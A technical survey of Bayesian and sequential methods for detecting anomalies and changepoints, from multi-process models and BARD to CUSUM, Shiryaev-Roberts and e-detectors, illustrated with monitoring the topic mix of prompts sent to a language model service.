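*Estimating and Forecasting Univariate and Multivariate Time Series Using Dynamic Linear Models* (Bolstad, 1990) describes a method in which one of k kinds of disturbance occurs at each time, and each kind has a known prior probability. One kind might be routine noise, another a stray value that affects only the current observation, and another a jump in the underlying level. For each kind, the method calculates what the level would now be and how probable the observation was if it had occurred, then weights the results by Bayes'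 rule.

With four kinds of disturbance, there are more than a million possible histories after ten observations. Harrison and Stevens kept only the latest two disturbances, which gives k² combinations for k kinds of disturbance. They merged combinations that shared a latest disturbance, replacing each group with a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The two-state filter needs no merging because its flag rates are fixed and only the weights change.

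Oakley (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, applied a four-model version to hourly urine output after heart surgery. The routine model had a prior probability of 117/120 at each hour, and the outlier, level-change and growth-change models had 1/120 each. Growth means the hourly trend. In one patient, the measurement at hour 25 was unexpectedly high. If it was an outlier, the underlying level was still −0.79 on the logarithmic scale of the model. If the level had changed, it was now about 0.18. The models made very different forecasts for the next hour:

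- Outlier: −0.81
- Level change: 0.16
- Growth change: 1.12

The next measurement was about −0.81, which showed that the one before it was an outlier. At hour 71 the same patient's output jumped again, and this time the measurement at hour 72 confirmed a real change. Bolstad says the method succeeds because it recalculates the probabilities for the previous observation when the next one arrives. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of model to watch for organ rejection after kidney transplants.

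West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, proposed a scheme that runs one routine model and checks it against a vaguer alternative. Oakley sets out its steps:

1. Divide the observation's predictive probability under the routine model by its predictive probability under the alternative. This ratio is a *Bayes factor*.
2. If the ratio falls below a threshold, e⁻² or about 0.135 in Oakley's application, treat the observation as missing and increase the uncertainty about the level and trend.
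3. Otherwise, multiply together the ratios from recent observations. A low product, or mild evidence against the routine model that continues for too long, also counts as a warning.

If the forecast is normal and the alternative is three times as wide, a single observation triggers step 2 when it is more than about 2.6 standard deviations from the forecast. Step 2 excludes that observation, so a stray value does no harm, and adds uncertainty, so the model can adapt quickly to the next few observations if the level has really changed.

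The scheme doesn't need a detailed description of the anomaly. *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix-variate Models* (2025), which extends the scheme, counts this as an advantage because little is usually known about how outliers arise. But according to *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016), a warning can mean a single outlier, an abrupt change, or a slower change that has built up over several observations. That paper adapts the scheme to counts, so its version would suit topic counts.

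### The abnormal region detector

A multi-process model handles stray values one at a time. *Bayesian detection of abnormal segments in multiple time series* (Bardwell and Fearnhead, 2018) instead treats a whole stretch of unusual data as one object. Bardwell and Fearnhead designed their method, the Bayesian Abnormal Region Detector (BARD), to find segments of DNA that some people carry in more or fewer copies than usual.

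BARD divides the data into normal and abnormal segments. The hidden state at each position has two parts, the end of the previous segment and the type of the current one. Each type has its own distribution of lengths, so the chance that a segment ends can depend on how long it has lasted. A normal segment is always followed by an abnormal one, while an abnormal segment can be followed by a normal one or by a different abnormality. A recursion similar to the run-length recursion updates the probability of every combination of starting point and type, and the pruning method of Fearnhead and Liu keeps the number of combinations manageable.

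The two-state filter is a special case of BARD with one stream, a known flag rate during anomalies and geometrically distributed segment lengths. In the filter example, normal segments average 1,000 prompts and anomalies average ten, so BARD's formula for the long-run share of abnormal data gives 10/1,010, or about 0.01, which matches the filter's resting level.

In BARD, normal data follow a fixed, known distribution, which does not have to be re-estimated after an anomaly. Each abnormal segment gets its own parameter, drawn from a prior. In the DNA application, that prior excludes values near the normal mean, which keeps the method from classifying a normal stretch as a very weak abnormal segment.

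BARD also allows an anomaly to affect only some of the series. For series k the probability of the data in an abnormal segment is

q × P(data given the abnormal distribution) + (1 − q) × P(data given the normal distribution)

where q is the prior probability that the anomaly affects that series. (Bardwell and Fearnhead allow a different q for each series.) The method multiplies these terms across all series and averages over the possible abnormal parameters. In one illustration only two of six people carry the abnormality, and the data from the others fit the normal distribution. For prompts, the series could be the hourly counts of 50 topics. A burst that slightly raised five of them could be detectable jointly even if none stood out alone.

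BARD assumes a permanent baseline, which is its drawback for monitoring. If coding rises permanently from 10% to 40% of prompts, the model cannot treat 40% as the new normal. It can only describe the new traffic as one very long abnormal segment or a series of abnormal segments.

### Chen and Wu's model of anomalies and changepoints

A monitor of prompts has to represent both short-lived anomalies and lasting changes. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) came close by adding single outliers to the run-length recursion. For each recent observation, the method calculates how well every run length explains the data if that observation is an outlier, then keeps the most probable version. But a viral riddle produces thousands of unusual prompts, and a method for isolated outliers doesn't use the fact that they arrive together.

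Chen and Wu, in *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series*, extend the recursion to anomalies that last for several observations. Their model attaches two indicators to each time t. The first, c, is 1 if the distribution changes at t. The second, a, is 1 if that change is the end of an anomaly. Together they determine the parameters of the data:

- c = 0: the parameters stay as they were.
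- c = 1 and a = 0: the model draws new parameters from the prior. This is either a changepoint or the start of an anomaly.
- c = 1 and a = 1: the parameters from just before the anomaly return.

The plain recursion lacks the last rule. In the example at the start of this section, the 20 unflagged prompts after the burst have a probability of about 0.66 under the old background and 1/21 under a fresh uniform prior. Allowing the old parameters to return therefore makes these prompts about 14 times as probable.

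The prior probability of a change depends on what happened last. The analyst chooses a maximum anomaly length Δt. If the latest change came within the last Δt observations and was not itself the end of an anomaly, the probability of another change is q₀. At all other times it is p₀. A second change within that window always counts as the end of an anomaly. If none comes, the first change counts as a changepoint. (The start of the data is an exception and counts as a changepoint from the beginning.)

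q₀ and Δt set the prior share of changes that turn out to be anomalies, which is 1 − (1 − q₀)^Δt. Chen and Wu used q₀ = 0.2 and Δt = 4 in their simulations, which makes the share 59%, and q₀ = 0.02 and Δt = 32 for hourly data on web searches, which makes it 48%. An operator who raises Δt, the maximum length of an anomaly, without lowering q₀ therefore also raises this share. The model also can't represent two real changepoints less than Δt apart, such as two product launches in the same week when Δt is ten days.

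### The recursion and its faster version

The exact bookkeeping needs two clocks, one for the time since the last changepoint and one for the time since the last anomaly ended. Chen and Wu's main algorithm calculates a joint probability for every pair of values. An anomaly that lasted k observations enters with a prior factor of

p₀ × (1 − q₀)^(k − 1) × q₀

Each term represents one beginning, k − 1 observations without an ending, and one ending. The algorithm adds these terms for every k up to Δt. The number of pairs of beginnings and endings grows with the square of the search range, so a range of 300 observations requires tens of thousands of pairs.

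A faster version tracks only the time since the latest change and the type of that change. Let S(r) be the joint probability of the data and a latest change r observations ago that began something, either an anomaly or a new regime. Let E(r) be the same for a change that ended an anomaly. Write π(r) for the predictive probability of the new observation given the data since that change, and π₀ for its probability under the fresh prior. Each new observation then requires four calculations:

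- An ended anomaly recedes: E′(r + 1) = E(r) × π(r) × (1 − p₀)
- An anomaly ends now: E′(0) = q₀ × π₀ × the sum of S(r) over r < Δt
- A recent beginning continues: S′(r + 1) = S(r) × π(r) × (1 − q₀) for r < Δt, and with p₀ in place of q₀ once r reaches Δt
- Something new begins: S′(0) = p₀ × π₀ × (the sum of S(r) over r ≥ Δt, plus the sum of all E(r))

Dividing by the total gives the posterior weights. As in Fearnhead and Liu's version, the weight at r = 0 responds to the data.

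To raise alarms, the algorithm works through these steps:

1. Find the most probable time of the latest change.
2. Among the hypotheses that place the latest change at that time or up to Δt observations later, calculate the share in which the change ended an anomaly. If the share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, report an anomaly and estimate when it began and ended.
3. Cut the anomaly out of the series, join the data on either side, and recalculate.
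4. Repeat until no anomalies remain.
5. Add up the weight close to the most probable time of the remaining change. If the total exceeds a second threshold, and enough data have arrived since the change, report a changepoint.

Step 3 deletes anomalies, so any remaining change should be a changepoint, and a single clock is enough. Computing time and memory then grow in proportion to the search range. In one timing test, the faster version took 11 seconds and the full version took 37 seconds.

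A large q₀ helps to find weak anomalies, but if it is too large, the share in step 2 exceeds the threshold even without evidence. Chen and Wu give an inequality to prevent this. By that formula, the prior share is 0.47 with their settings for search data, below the threshold of 0.5. It is 0.55 with their simulation settings, so there the algorithm depends more on a later check that discards false anomalies.

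### Where the algorithm departs from the model

The formula for E′(0) uses the fresh prior π₀, even though the model requires the old parameters to return. Chen and Wu relaxed this requirement to keep the computation manageable, which loses the factor of 14 in the 20-prompt example. They argue that averaging over many possible segmentations reduces the damage, but acknowledge that ignoring the similarity between the data before and after an anomaly makes the anomaly harder to recognize.

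The algorithm recovers the old background only after it classifies the burst as an anomaly and removes it. Removing the eight riddle prompts joins the first 1,000 prompts and the latest 20 into one run of 1,020. The algorithm therefore lacks the old background while it is classifying the burst.

In the other two departures, the algorithm allows one anomaly to come straight after another, which the model forbids, and handles *spurious anomalies*, which are brief transitions at a real changepoint. Suppose a new coding tool raises coding from 10% of prompts to 70% on launch day, and the share then settles at 40%. Launch day looks like an anomaly, but the share never returns to 10%. The algorithm removes the suspected anomaly, estimates the latest change again, and classifies the removed stretch as spurious if it lies close to that change. Without the removal, the algorithm might overlook the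 changepoint.

The method assumes that anomalies follow the same family of distributions as normal data, which Chen and Wu note may be untrue when a system behaves abnormally. It also reports only the latest changepoint at each moment, so users can't tell whether alarms on Monday and Tuesday refer to the same shift.

### Making the update robust to outliers

Another group of methods tries to stop unusual observations from causing alarms at all. In the standard recursion, there is no limit to how strongly a single observation can favor a change. Suppose a monitored score normally follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a fresh run predicts a standard deviation of 10. A score of 8 then favors a change by a factor of nearly six trillion.

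*Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) proves that only a bounded loss, one that stops growing as an observation gets more extreme, is robust to arbitrarily extreme outliers. Its method divides the data into segments with the lowest total loss and does not calculate posterior probabilities.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, brought bounded losses to the run-length recursion. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies a weight by the predictive probability f of the observation, which is the same as adding a loss of −log f. That loss has no upper limit as f approaches zero. Their version uses

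loss = −f(x)^β / β + (1 / (1 + β)) × ∫ f(z)^(1 + β) dz

and multiplies the weight by e^(−loss). When f(x) approaches zero the first term vanishes, so the loss levels off. With β = 0.15, a value from one of their experiments, the score of 8 favors a change by a factor of about 59, and in this example no score can do much better. At a hazard of 1/100 the prior odds against a change are 99 to 1, so one outlier isn't enough. Knoblauch and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for Bayesian linear regression under mild conditions.

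They apply the same idea to the parameter estimates, so an outlier neither triggers an alarm nor distorts the background much. They call the method doubly robust for this reason. Using a predictive distribution with heavier tails is simpler but helps surprisingly little, because it makes the outlier more probable under both the old run and the fresh run, and the weights depend on the ratio of these two probabilities.

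Their method is slow because it needs an approximation for every run length at every step. It is also very sensitive to β. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) replaces the β loss with one based on the slope of the log density and chooses weights that limit the influence of extreme values. For common families of distributions, each update is then a short exact calculation, and the method ran more than ten times as fast as its predecessor in the paper's experiments. In Dow Jones data from the day of the "Twitter flash crash" in April 2013, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the standard recursion found three changepoints and the robust one found none. Because the method needs a slope, it suits continuous scores or compressed embeddings better than counts.

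Raising no alarm for the flash crash was right if the goal was to detect a lasting change in the market. An operator of a language model may want an alarm for a short-lived anomaly, since a two-hour burst of attempts to extract dangerous instructions might be the most important event of the month. A robust recursion has no separate hypothesis for such a burst, so it either gives the prompts little weight and reports nothing, or reports a change if enough of them arrive. In the example above, two scores of 8 would favor a change by a factor of roughly 59², or about 3,500, which easily outweighs the prior odds. The guarantee covers only a single outlier, so a long burst can still appear as two changepoints.

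Robust updating is therefore useful against isolated bad data, such as a corrupted batch, but bursts that matter in themselves should be handled with a model of anomalies. A detector could combine the two, though the robust loss would also weaken the evidence from the first few prompts of a real burst.

### Why classification has to wait

A short-lived anomaly can look exactly like a lasting change when it starts. If both raise the flag rate from 2% to 50%, each prompt has the same probability under either hypothesis. A detector can establish within a few prompts that something has changed, but the likelihood ratio between "anomaly" and "lasting change" stays at 1. Only the prior distinguishes them until the traffic returns to normal or the flag rate stays high for longer than expected of an anomaly.

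The length of the wait depends on how likely an anomaly is to end at each prompt. Suppose anomalies are ten times as common as lasting changes, and an anomaly has a 0.1 probability of ending at each prompt. Each further prompt from the unusual traffic then multiplies the odds in favor of a lasting change by 1/0.9. After 22 such prompts, a lasting change is about as likely as an anomaly.

On a busy system, 22 prompts arrive almost instantly. T-Tech receives about 45 requests per second, so an ending probability of 0.1 would describe bursts that last under a quarter of a second on average. For bursts that average four hours, the ending probability has to be about 1 in 640,000. The odds then become even after about nine hours. Heavier traffic wouldn't shorten this wait. It makes a change detectable sooner and helps to detect its end sooner, but it contains no information about how long the change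 will last.

A fixed maximum length requires a similar wait. When Chen and Wu analyzed hourly searches with Δt = 32, they also waited for at least 32 more hours of data before confirming an anomaly, so that they wouldn't count a pattern repeating at certain times of day as several anomalies.

A detector can distinguish anomalies from lasting changes sooner if they differ in content as well as duration. For example, a viral riddle produces thousands of near-identical prompts, whereas a new coding tool brings varied ones. If the monitoring statistic includes the share of near-duplicates, an anomaly model that assigns high probability to a large share can gain weight over a model of lasting change within the first few dozen prompts. This requires the operator to know in advance what anomalies look like, and the detector would still have to wait for an unfamiliar kind of burst to end.

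## What the theorems guarantee when normal traffic is stable

The posterior weights of the run-length recursion come with no guarantee about false alarms or delay. The theory of *quickest change detection* provides such guarantees for a simple case, in which prompts are independent and their distribution changes once, from one known distribution to another.

### Shiryaev's rule

Albert Shiryaev solved the Bayesian version of the problem in work that *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces back to 1961. In this version, the change comes at each prompt with probability ρ, the constant hazard of the run-length recursion. The operator accepts a probability of at most α that the alarm comes before the change, and Shiryaev looked for the rule with the shortest average delay within that limit.

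The best rule is to raise an alarm as soon as the posterior probability p that a change has occurred reaches a threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, update this probability in the same two steps as the two-state anomaly filter, with an ending probability of zero because the change is permanent.

A threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. When the alarm goes off, the posterior probability of a change, p, is at least 1 − α, so the probability that nothing has changed yet is at most α. Averaging over all possible alarms gives the same bound. The bound is often loose because the posterior tends to jump past the threshold. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, a threshold of 99% led to false alarms in 0.56% of runs, compared with the bound of 1%.

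The limit α applies to each change, so the rate of false alarms per prompt also depends on ρ. With α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.001, changes come once per thousand prompts on average and about one alarm in a hundred is false, which gives roughly one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary prompts.

### How long detection takes

For small α, the average delay of Shiryaev's rule is approximately

delay = |log α| / (I + |log(1 − ρ)|)

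with natural logarithms. No rule with the same limit on false alarms can do better to this order of accuracy. The information number I is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new distribution from the old one, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of a prompt after the change. It measures how much evidence each new prompt contributes. If a topic's share of prompts moves from a to b,

I = b × log(b/a) + (1 − b) × log((1 − b)/(1 − a))

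With α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.001, the formula gives these delays:

| Shift in the topic's share | I | Delay in prompts | Delay if the prior contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 0.0843 | 54 | 55 |
| 2% to 3% | 0.0022 | 1,430 | 2,080 |

The second term in the denominator, |log(1 − ρ)|, is about 0.001 here. It reflects that a change is more likely to have happened as time passes, whatever the prompts contain. This term is about 1% of the denominator for the larger shift and almost a third for the smaller one. The assumed change rate therefore matters most for small shifts, where an alarm may reflect the operator's prior expectations nearly as much as the traffic.

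Veeravalli and Banerjee show that when the prior term is much larger than I, a rule that ignores the prompts and raises an alarm once the prior probability of a change reaches 1 − α has the same first-order delay as the rule that uses them. With the values above, the alarm would come after about 4,600 prompts. In the opposite case, *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) shows that the delay becomes |log α| / I when the assumed change rate shrinks to zero along with α in a suitable way.

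The formula can be quite inaccurate at practical values of α. In the same simulation with a threshold of 99%, where the mean rose by one standard deviation and ρ was 0.01, it gives a delay of 9.0 observations, but the simulated delay was 13.9. The formula is too low mainly because it omits the starting odds. With ρ = 0.001, the odds of a change at any particular prompt start at 1 to 999 and have to reach 99 to 1, an increase by a factor of about 99,000. The logarithm of that factor is 11.5, so at 0.0843 per prompt, collecting enough evidence takes about 136 prompts. The posterior adds up the evidence for all possible starting times, so the true average delay for the 2%-to-10% shift is lower than 136 prompts, but it is well above the formula's 54.

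A low change rate adds little detection delay on a busy system. At T-Tech's volume, with one expected change a month, the same calculation gives a delay of about 275 prompts for the larger shift and 10,500 for the smaller. At 45 requests a second, that is about six seconds and four minutes, if the requests are independent.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts

An operator who has no idea how often traffic changes may prefer a rule without a prior. The statistician E. S. Page proposed one in 1954, the cumulative sum or *CUSUM*. It keeps a running total W of log-likelihood ratios and never lets it fall below zero:

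W = max(0, previous W + log L)

L is the likelihood ratio of the latest prompt. For a shift from 2% to 10% in the share of prompts on a topic, each topic prompt adds 1.61 to the total and every other prompt subtracts 0.085. In normal traffic the total keeps returning to zero. After the change it rises by an average of 0.0843 per prompt, which equals I. An alarm threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ prompts before a false alarm. If γ is 1,000, the threshold is 6.9, and five topic prompts in a row are enough to reach it.

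Without a prior, one cannot average the delay over possible change times, so the theorems concern the worst case. In 1971 Gary Lorden defined this as the longest average delay over every possible change time and every possible sequence of prompts before the change. He proved that CUSUM comes close to the minimum worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM attains the minimum exactly for every γ, provided the threshold is set so that the average run length equals γ.

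The minimum delay is about log γ / I when γ is large. With γ = 1,000, this is 82 prompts for the shift from 2% to 10% and about 3,120 for the shift from 2% to 3%. The second figure can't be a real minimum, because an alarm that sounds at every thousandth prompt, regardless of the traffic, also has an average run length of 1,000 and is never more than 1,000 prompts late. For such a small shift, the approximation only becomes meaningful when the operator demands far fewer false alarms. With γ at one million, it gives about 6,240 prompts.

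The *Shiryaev-Roberts* statistic R is an alternative that is just as easy to compute:

R = (1 + previous R) × L

CUSUM uses the evidence for the single best starting time, while R adds up the evidence for all of them. Under Shiryaev's rule, the posterior odds divided by the prior parameter ρ approach R as ρ goes to zero. Setting the alarm threshold for R at γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ.

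Tartakovsky, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2012), in *Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods*, argue that Shiryaev-Roberts suits long-running monitors better than CUSUM. In their setting, an operator restarts the detector from scratch after each false alarm, and the real change comes only after many false alarms. Shiryaev-Roberts has the shortest possible average detection delay in this setting, for every γ. Lorden's criterion gives more weight to a change that occurs when the detector would be slowest to catch it, for instance just after launch.

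The two criteria lead to a modest difference in practice. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a rise of half a standard deviation in a Gaussian mean and tuned four detectors to the same average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the shortest delay when the change came at the start. Shiryaev-Roberts was faster for later changes, and so were two versions of Shiryaev's rule, which performed similarly to it despite assuming change rates of 1/1,000 and 1/50. Setting the threshold by simulating false alarms, instead of relying on the posterior probability, therefore removes much of the effect of a wrong change rate.

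### E-detectors and the betting argument

Classical CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts need a full probability distribution for normal traffic. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) replace the likelihood ratio with a bet, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee under much weaker assumptions.

Suppose an operator bets against the claim that a topic makes up at most 2% of prompts. Each dollar staked becomes $5 if the next prompt concerns the topic and about $0.92 if it doesn't. If the share is exactly 2%, the average return is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the share is lower, the operator loses money on average. Before each prompt, the operator adds one dollar and stakes everything, including past winnings. The total M then follows the Shiryaev-Roberts formula, with the betting return in place of L.

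The operator raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. (Here α is a false-alarm rate per prompt, not the probability of a premature alarm as in Shiryaev's problem.) The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. While nothing has changed, no bet makes money on average. Whatever rule the operator uses to stop, as long as it doesn't look ahead, the average total at that point is at most the average number of dollars paid in, which is the number of prompts.
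2. At the alarm, the total is at least 1/α.
3. The average number of prompts before a false alarm is therefore at least 1/α.

With α = 0.001, the alarm is raised when the accounts total at least $1,000. If every game is fair or losing, the player has on average paid in at least $1,000 by then. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as any nonnegative statistic with the property in step 1. The CUSUM version uses the largest account instead of the total. It satisfies the same bound, but with the same threshold it never raises the alarm earlier than the total does.

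This argument holds for any sample size and doesn't require prompts to follow a particular family of distributions. For a toxicity score x between 0 and 1 whose mean under normal traffic is at most m, a return of 1 + λ(x − m) is a valid bet if λ is positive and small enough to keep the return positive. Shin and colleagues demonstrated the approach on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no game's point difference exceeded 80 and that the team's average difference before the change was −1 or lower. With α = 0.001, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

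The detection delay also has a bound that holds at any α, though only for independent prompts after the change:

average delay ≤ log(1/α) / E + V / E² + 1

E and V are the mean and variance of the logarithm of the return after the change. For the shift from 2% to 10% with α = 0.001, the bound is 82 + 36 + 1, or about 119 prompts. The first term is log γ / I, and the other two account for the random variation that the first-order formula leaves out.

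The operator rarely knows the new share in advance, but the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the operator could run ten, each set for a different new share, and average them. In the worst case, the largest of the ten must reach ten times the threshold before the average reaches it. This takes log 10 / 0.0843, or about 27 more prompts, if one of the ten is set for the correct share of 10%. The operator cannot use the largest value at each moment instead of the average, because that maximum generally breaks the property in step 1.

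Shin and colleagues also describe a stricter version for an operator who wants the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm to be at most α. The starting stakes must then shrink over time so that their sum over the whole future is at most one dollar. The delay therefore typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so a monitor that has run for a year without an alarm reacts more slowly than a new one.

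Setting a fair bet requires knowing the true average of the monitoring statistic in normal traffic. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) estimate this average from a reference sample and let the bettor change the statistic before each observation. Their guarantee becomes exact only as the reference sample grows without bound, and the choice of statistic must not depend on that sample. They have also tried the method on text. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) instead uses a framework in which the distributions before and after the change are both unknown members of the same class.

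### The restarted Bayesian detector

None of these guarantees covers the run-length recursion, which learns the background as it goes. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (Alami, Maillard and Féraud, 2020) points out that the original algorithm "performs no detection at all", since it only maintains weights. In 2020 its false-alarm rate and detection delay were still an open problem. They are hard to analyze because the weight of each new run sums over every possible set of earlier changepoints, and after 30 prompts there are more than 268 million such sets.

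Alami and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm in three ways for streams of yes-or-no observations:

- A new run's starting weight reflects only one history, in which nothing has changed since the last restart.
- A quantity η, which depends on the number of prompts before and after the suspected change, replaces the hazard.
- An alarm occurs when any newer run outweighs the run that began at the last restart. The algorithm then deletes all runs and starts afresh.

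In effect, the algorithm compares "one change at this prompt" with "no change", using a uniform prior on each share, and raises an alarm if the likelihood ratio exceeds 1/η. This ratio was 506 in the example of three prompts on the topic after twenty without it.

The first theorem gives an explicit upper limit on η. If η is below this limit, the probability of any false alarm before the next real change is at most δ, however long the wait. This holds for any background share, and the operator doesn't need to know it. But the guarantee requires much more evidence than the earlier calculation did. After twenty prompts without the topic, with δ = 5% and the theorem's other constant near its most lenient value, the ratio has to exceed nearly three million, which takes ten topic prompts in a row. The ordinary recursion with a hazard of 1/100 favored a change after three, but without any limit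 on its false alarms.

A second theorem bounds the delay with high probability if η is not too small. The bound is smaller when the shift is larger and when the record before the change is longer. Alami and colleagues show that the bound matches a known lower limit, log(1/δ) / I, which applies as δ goes to zero and only if the stable period before the change is long compared with log(1/δ). *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the method to observations that fall into one of several categories, such as K topics, and also bounds the delay.

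Other algorithms also need a long stable period. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) proves that no method can reliably track repeated changes when the squared size of the shift, times the number of observations between changes, divided by the variance, is below roughly log(1/α). For a topic whose share of prompts moves between 2% and 3%, with α = 0.01, this threshold is about 900 prompts between changes, up to a constant factor. For moves between 2% and 10%, it is about 14.

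### When a late alarm is worthless

Average delay is the wrong measure for a short-lived change. If a burst of attempts to extract dangerous instructions lasts for forty prompts, an alarm after sixty comes too late to stop any of them. In the theory of *transient changes*, the goal is to maximize the probability of an alarm within m observations of the onset.

*Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) explains that statisticians had long known the best rule for a deadline of one observation (m = 1) and for no deadline. When m = 1, the detector should look only at the latest observation, as in the control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories in the 1920s. When there is no deadline, CUSUM is best. No optimal rule was available at the time for deadlines in between.

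A common compromise is the *finite moving average*, which adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last w observations. For yes-or-no flags, this is equivalent to counting the flags. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when at least 5 of the last 40 prompts concern the topic. If 2% of prompts in normal traffic concern the topic, any given window has about a 0.12% chance of meeting this condition. A window that exactly covers a 40-prompt burst, in which the share rises to 10%, has a 37% chance.

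The window's length has to match the burst's, and *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the method seems sensitive to a mismatch. A window of 400 prompts normally contains about eight on the topic, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the forty-prompt burst, which would add only about three, is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Restricting CUSUM to a window does not solve this, because *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) reports that a windowed CUSUM with a suitable variable threshold and the finite moving average perform equally well as the permitted false-alarm probability goes to zero.

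*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) has since found an exactly optimal rule for intermediate deadlines, in a model where traffic may depart from normal and return several times. The rule is a truncated Shiryaev-Roberts test, which sums the likelihood ratios for starting times within the latest m observations and leaves out earlier ones. It is optimal on average over possible onset times, with less weight on times the detector is unlikely to reach without a false alarm. The paper also treats worst-case versions of the problem.

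Even an optimal rule is limited by the evidence in the burst. Forty prompts, with 10% on the topic, add 3.4 units of log-likelihood on average, half of the 6.9 that CUSUM needs for a guaranteed average run length of 1,000. If half the prompts were on the topic, the burst would need only five or six prompts to reach 6.9 on average. A concentrated attack is therefore easy to catch in time, but the same attack diluted by ordinary traffic may end before any detector can respond.

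The average run length is also a weak safeguard. A detector that raises a false alarm at the first prompt half the time, and at the 2,000th otherwise, has an average run length of about 1,000. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) instead limits the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of a set length, given that none has occurred before it. This limit rules out detectors like the one above, and the paper shows that it is stricter than a limit on the average run length.

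### What the guarantees assume

The main false-alarm guarantees rest on different assumptions about traffic before the change:

| Rule | Assumption about normal traffic | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev | Known distribution and known change rate | Probability that the alarm precedes the change |
| CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts | Known distribution | Average run length to false alarm |
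| E-detector | No bet makes money on average, given all earlier prompts | Average run length to false alarm |
| Restarted Bayesian detector | Independent prompts with an unknown but constant share | Probability of any false alarm before the change |

For the first three, the operator has to estimate the truth from a reference sample, and ordinary sampling error can void the guarantee. If a topic's real share is 2%, a sample of 1,000 prompts will contain 15 or fewer on the topic about 15% of the time. An operator who saw 15, estimated the normal share at 1.5%, and bet on a rise to 10% would gain 2.9% per prompt on average even if nothing had changed. A larger sample helps, and so does a deliberately high estimate of the normal share, though the higher estimate slows detection.

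Dependence between prompts is just as damaging. E-detectors allow dependence only if each bet is fair *given everything that came before*. Suppose someone is in the middle of a session about the topic, and their next prompt has a 50% chance of concerning it. The bet that was fair at 2% then returns $2.96 per dollar on average. Taking one prompt per session or template brings the data closer to the assumption but leaves fewer observations.

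The delay results require more assumptions than the false-alarm results. Most delay results apply only to an abrupt change to a distribution that then stays fixed, which excludes drift. The optimal rules also require the operator to know the new distribution in advance.

The most demanding assumption is that the background, meaning normal traffic, doesn't change. The restarted detector can learn an unknown share only if it is constant, and an e-detector tolerates changes in the background only within the range its bets allow for. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that practitioners periodically re-estimate the normal mean and variance of computer network traffic because neither is stable over long periods. Each new estimate then serves as the known background, and the guarantees can fail if normal traffic changes before the next estimate.

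## What follows in theory when normal traffic has no stable base rates

"Base rate" can mean either the rate at which changes occur or the mix of normal traffic. When the change rate is unstable, an operator can no longer tell how far to trust an alarm. An unstable traffic mix is a more serious problem, because the detector then has no fixed baseline to compare each prompt with.

### What an alarm is worth

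Suppose a detector checks traffic in one-hour windows. It raises an alarm in 90% of the windows that contain an anomaly and in 1% of the windows that don't. By Bayes' rule,

share of alarms that are true = 0.9 × P / (0.9 × P + 0.01 × (1 − P))

where P is the proportion of windows that contain an anomaly. If P is one in 100, 48% of alarms are true. If P is one in 1,000, only 8% are. The detector is the same in both cases. Over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the second operator would receive about ten false alarms and slightly less than one true alarm on average.

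In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson did this calculation for attacks on a small computer network. The network logs 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 adds one false alarm a day, so about 66% of alarms are true. At a rate of one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are true. At the lower false-alarm rate, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of true alarms only from 58% to 66%. Axelsson also cites studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggest that most have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

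When the change rate is unstable, the share of past alarms that were true is a poor guide to whether the next one is. If half of last year's alarms were true and anomalies have since become ten times rarer, most of this year's alarms will be false. To keep half of its alarms true at one anomaly per 1,000 windows, the detector in the example would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

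Unstable base rates affect Bayesian detectors too. If the prior probability of a change is set at 1/100 but the true figure is 1/1,000, a reported posterior of 90% should be about 47%.

### Learning the change rate from the data

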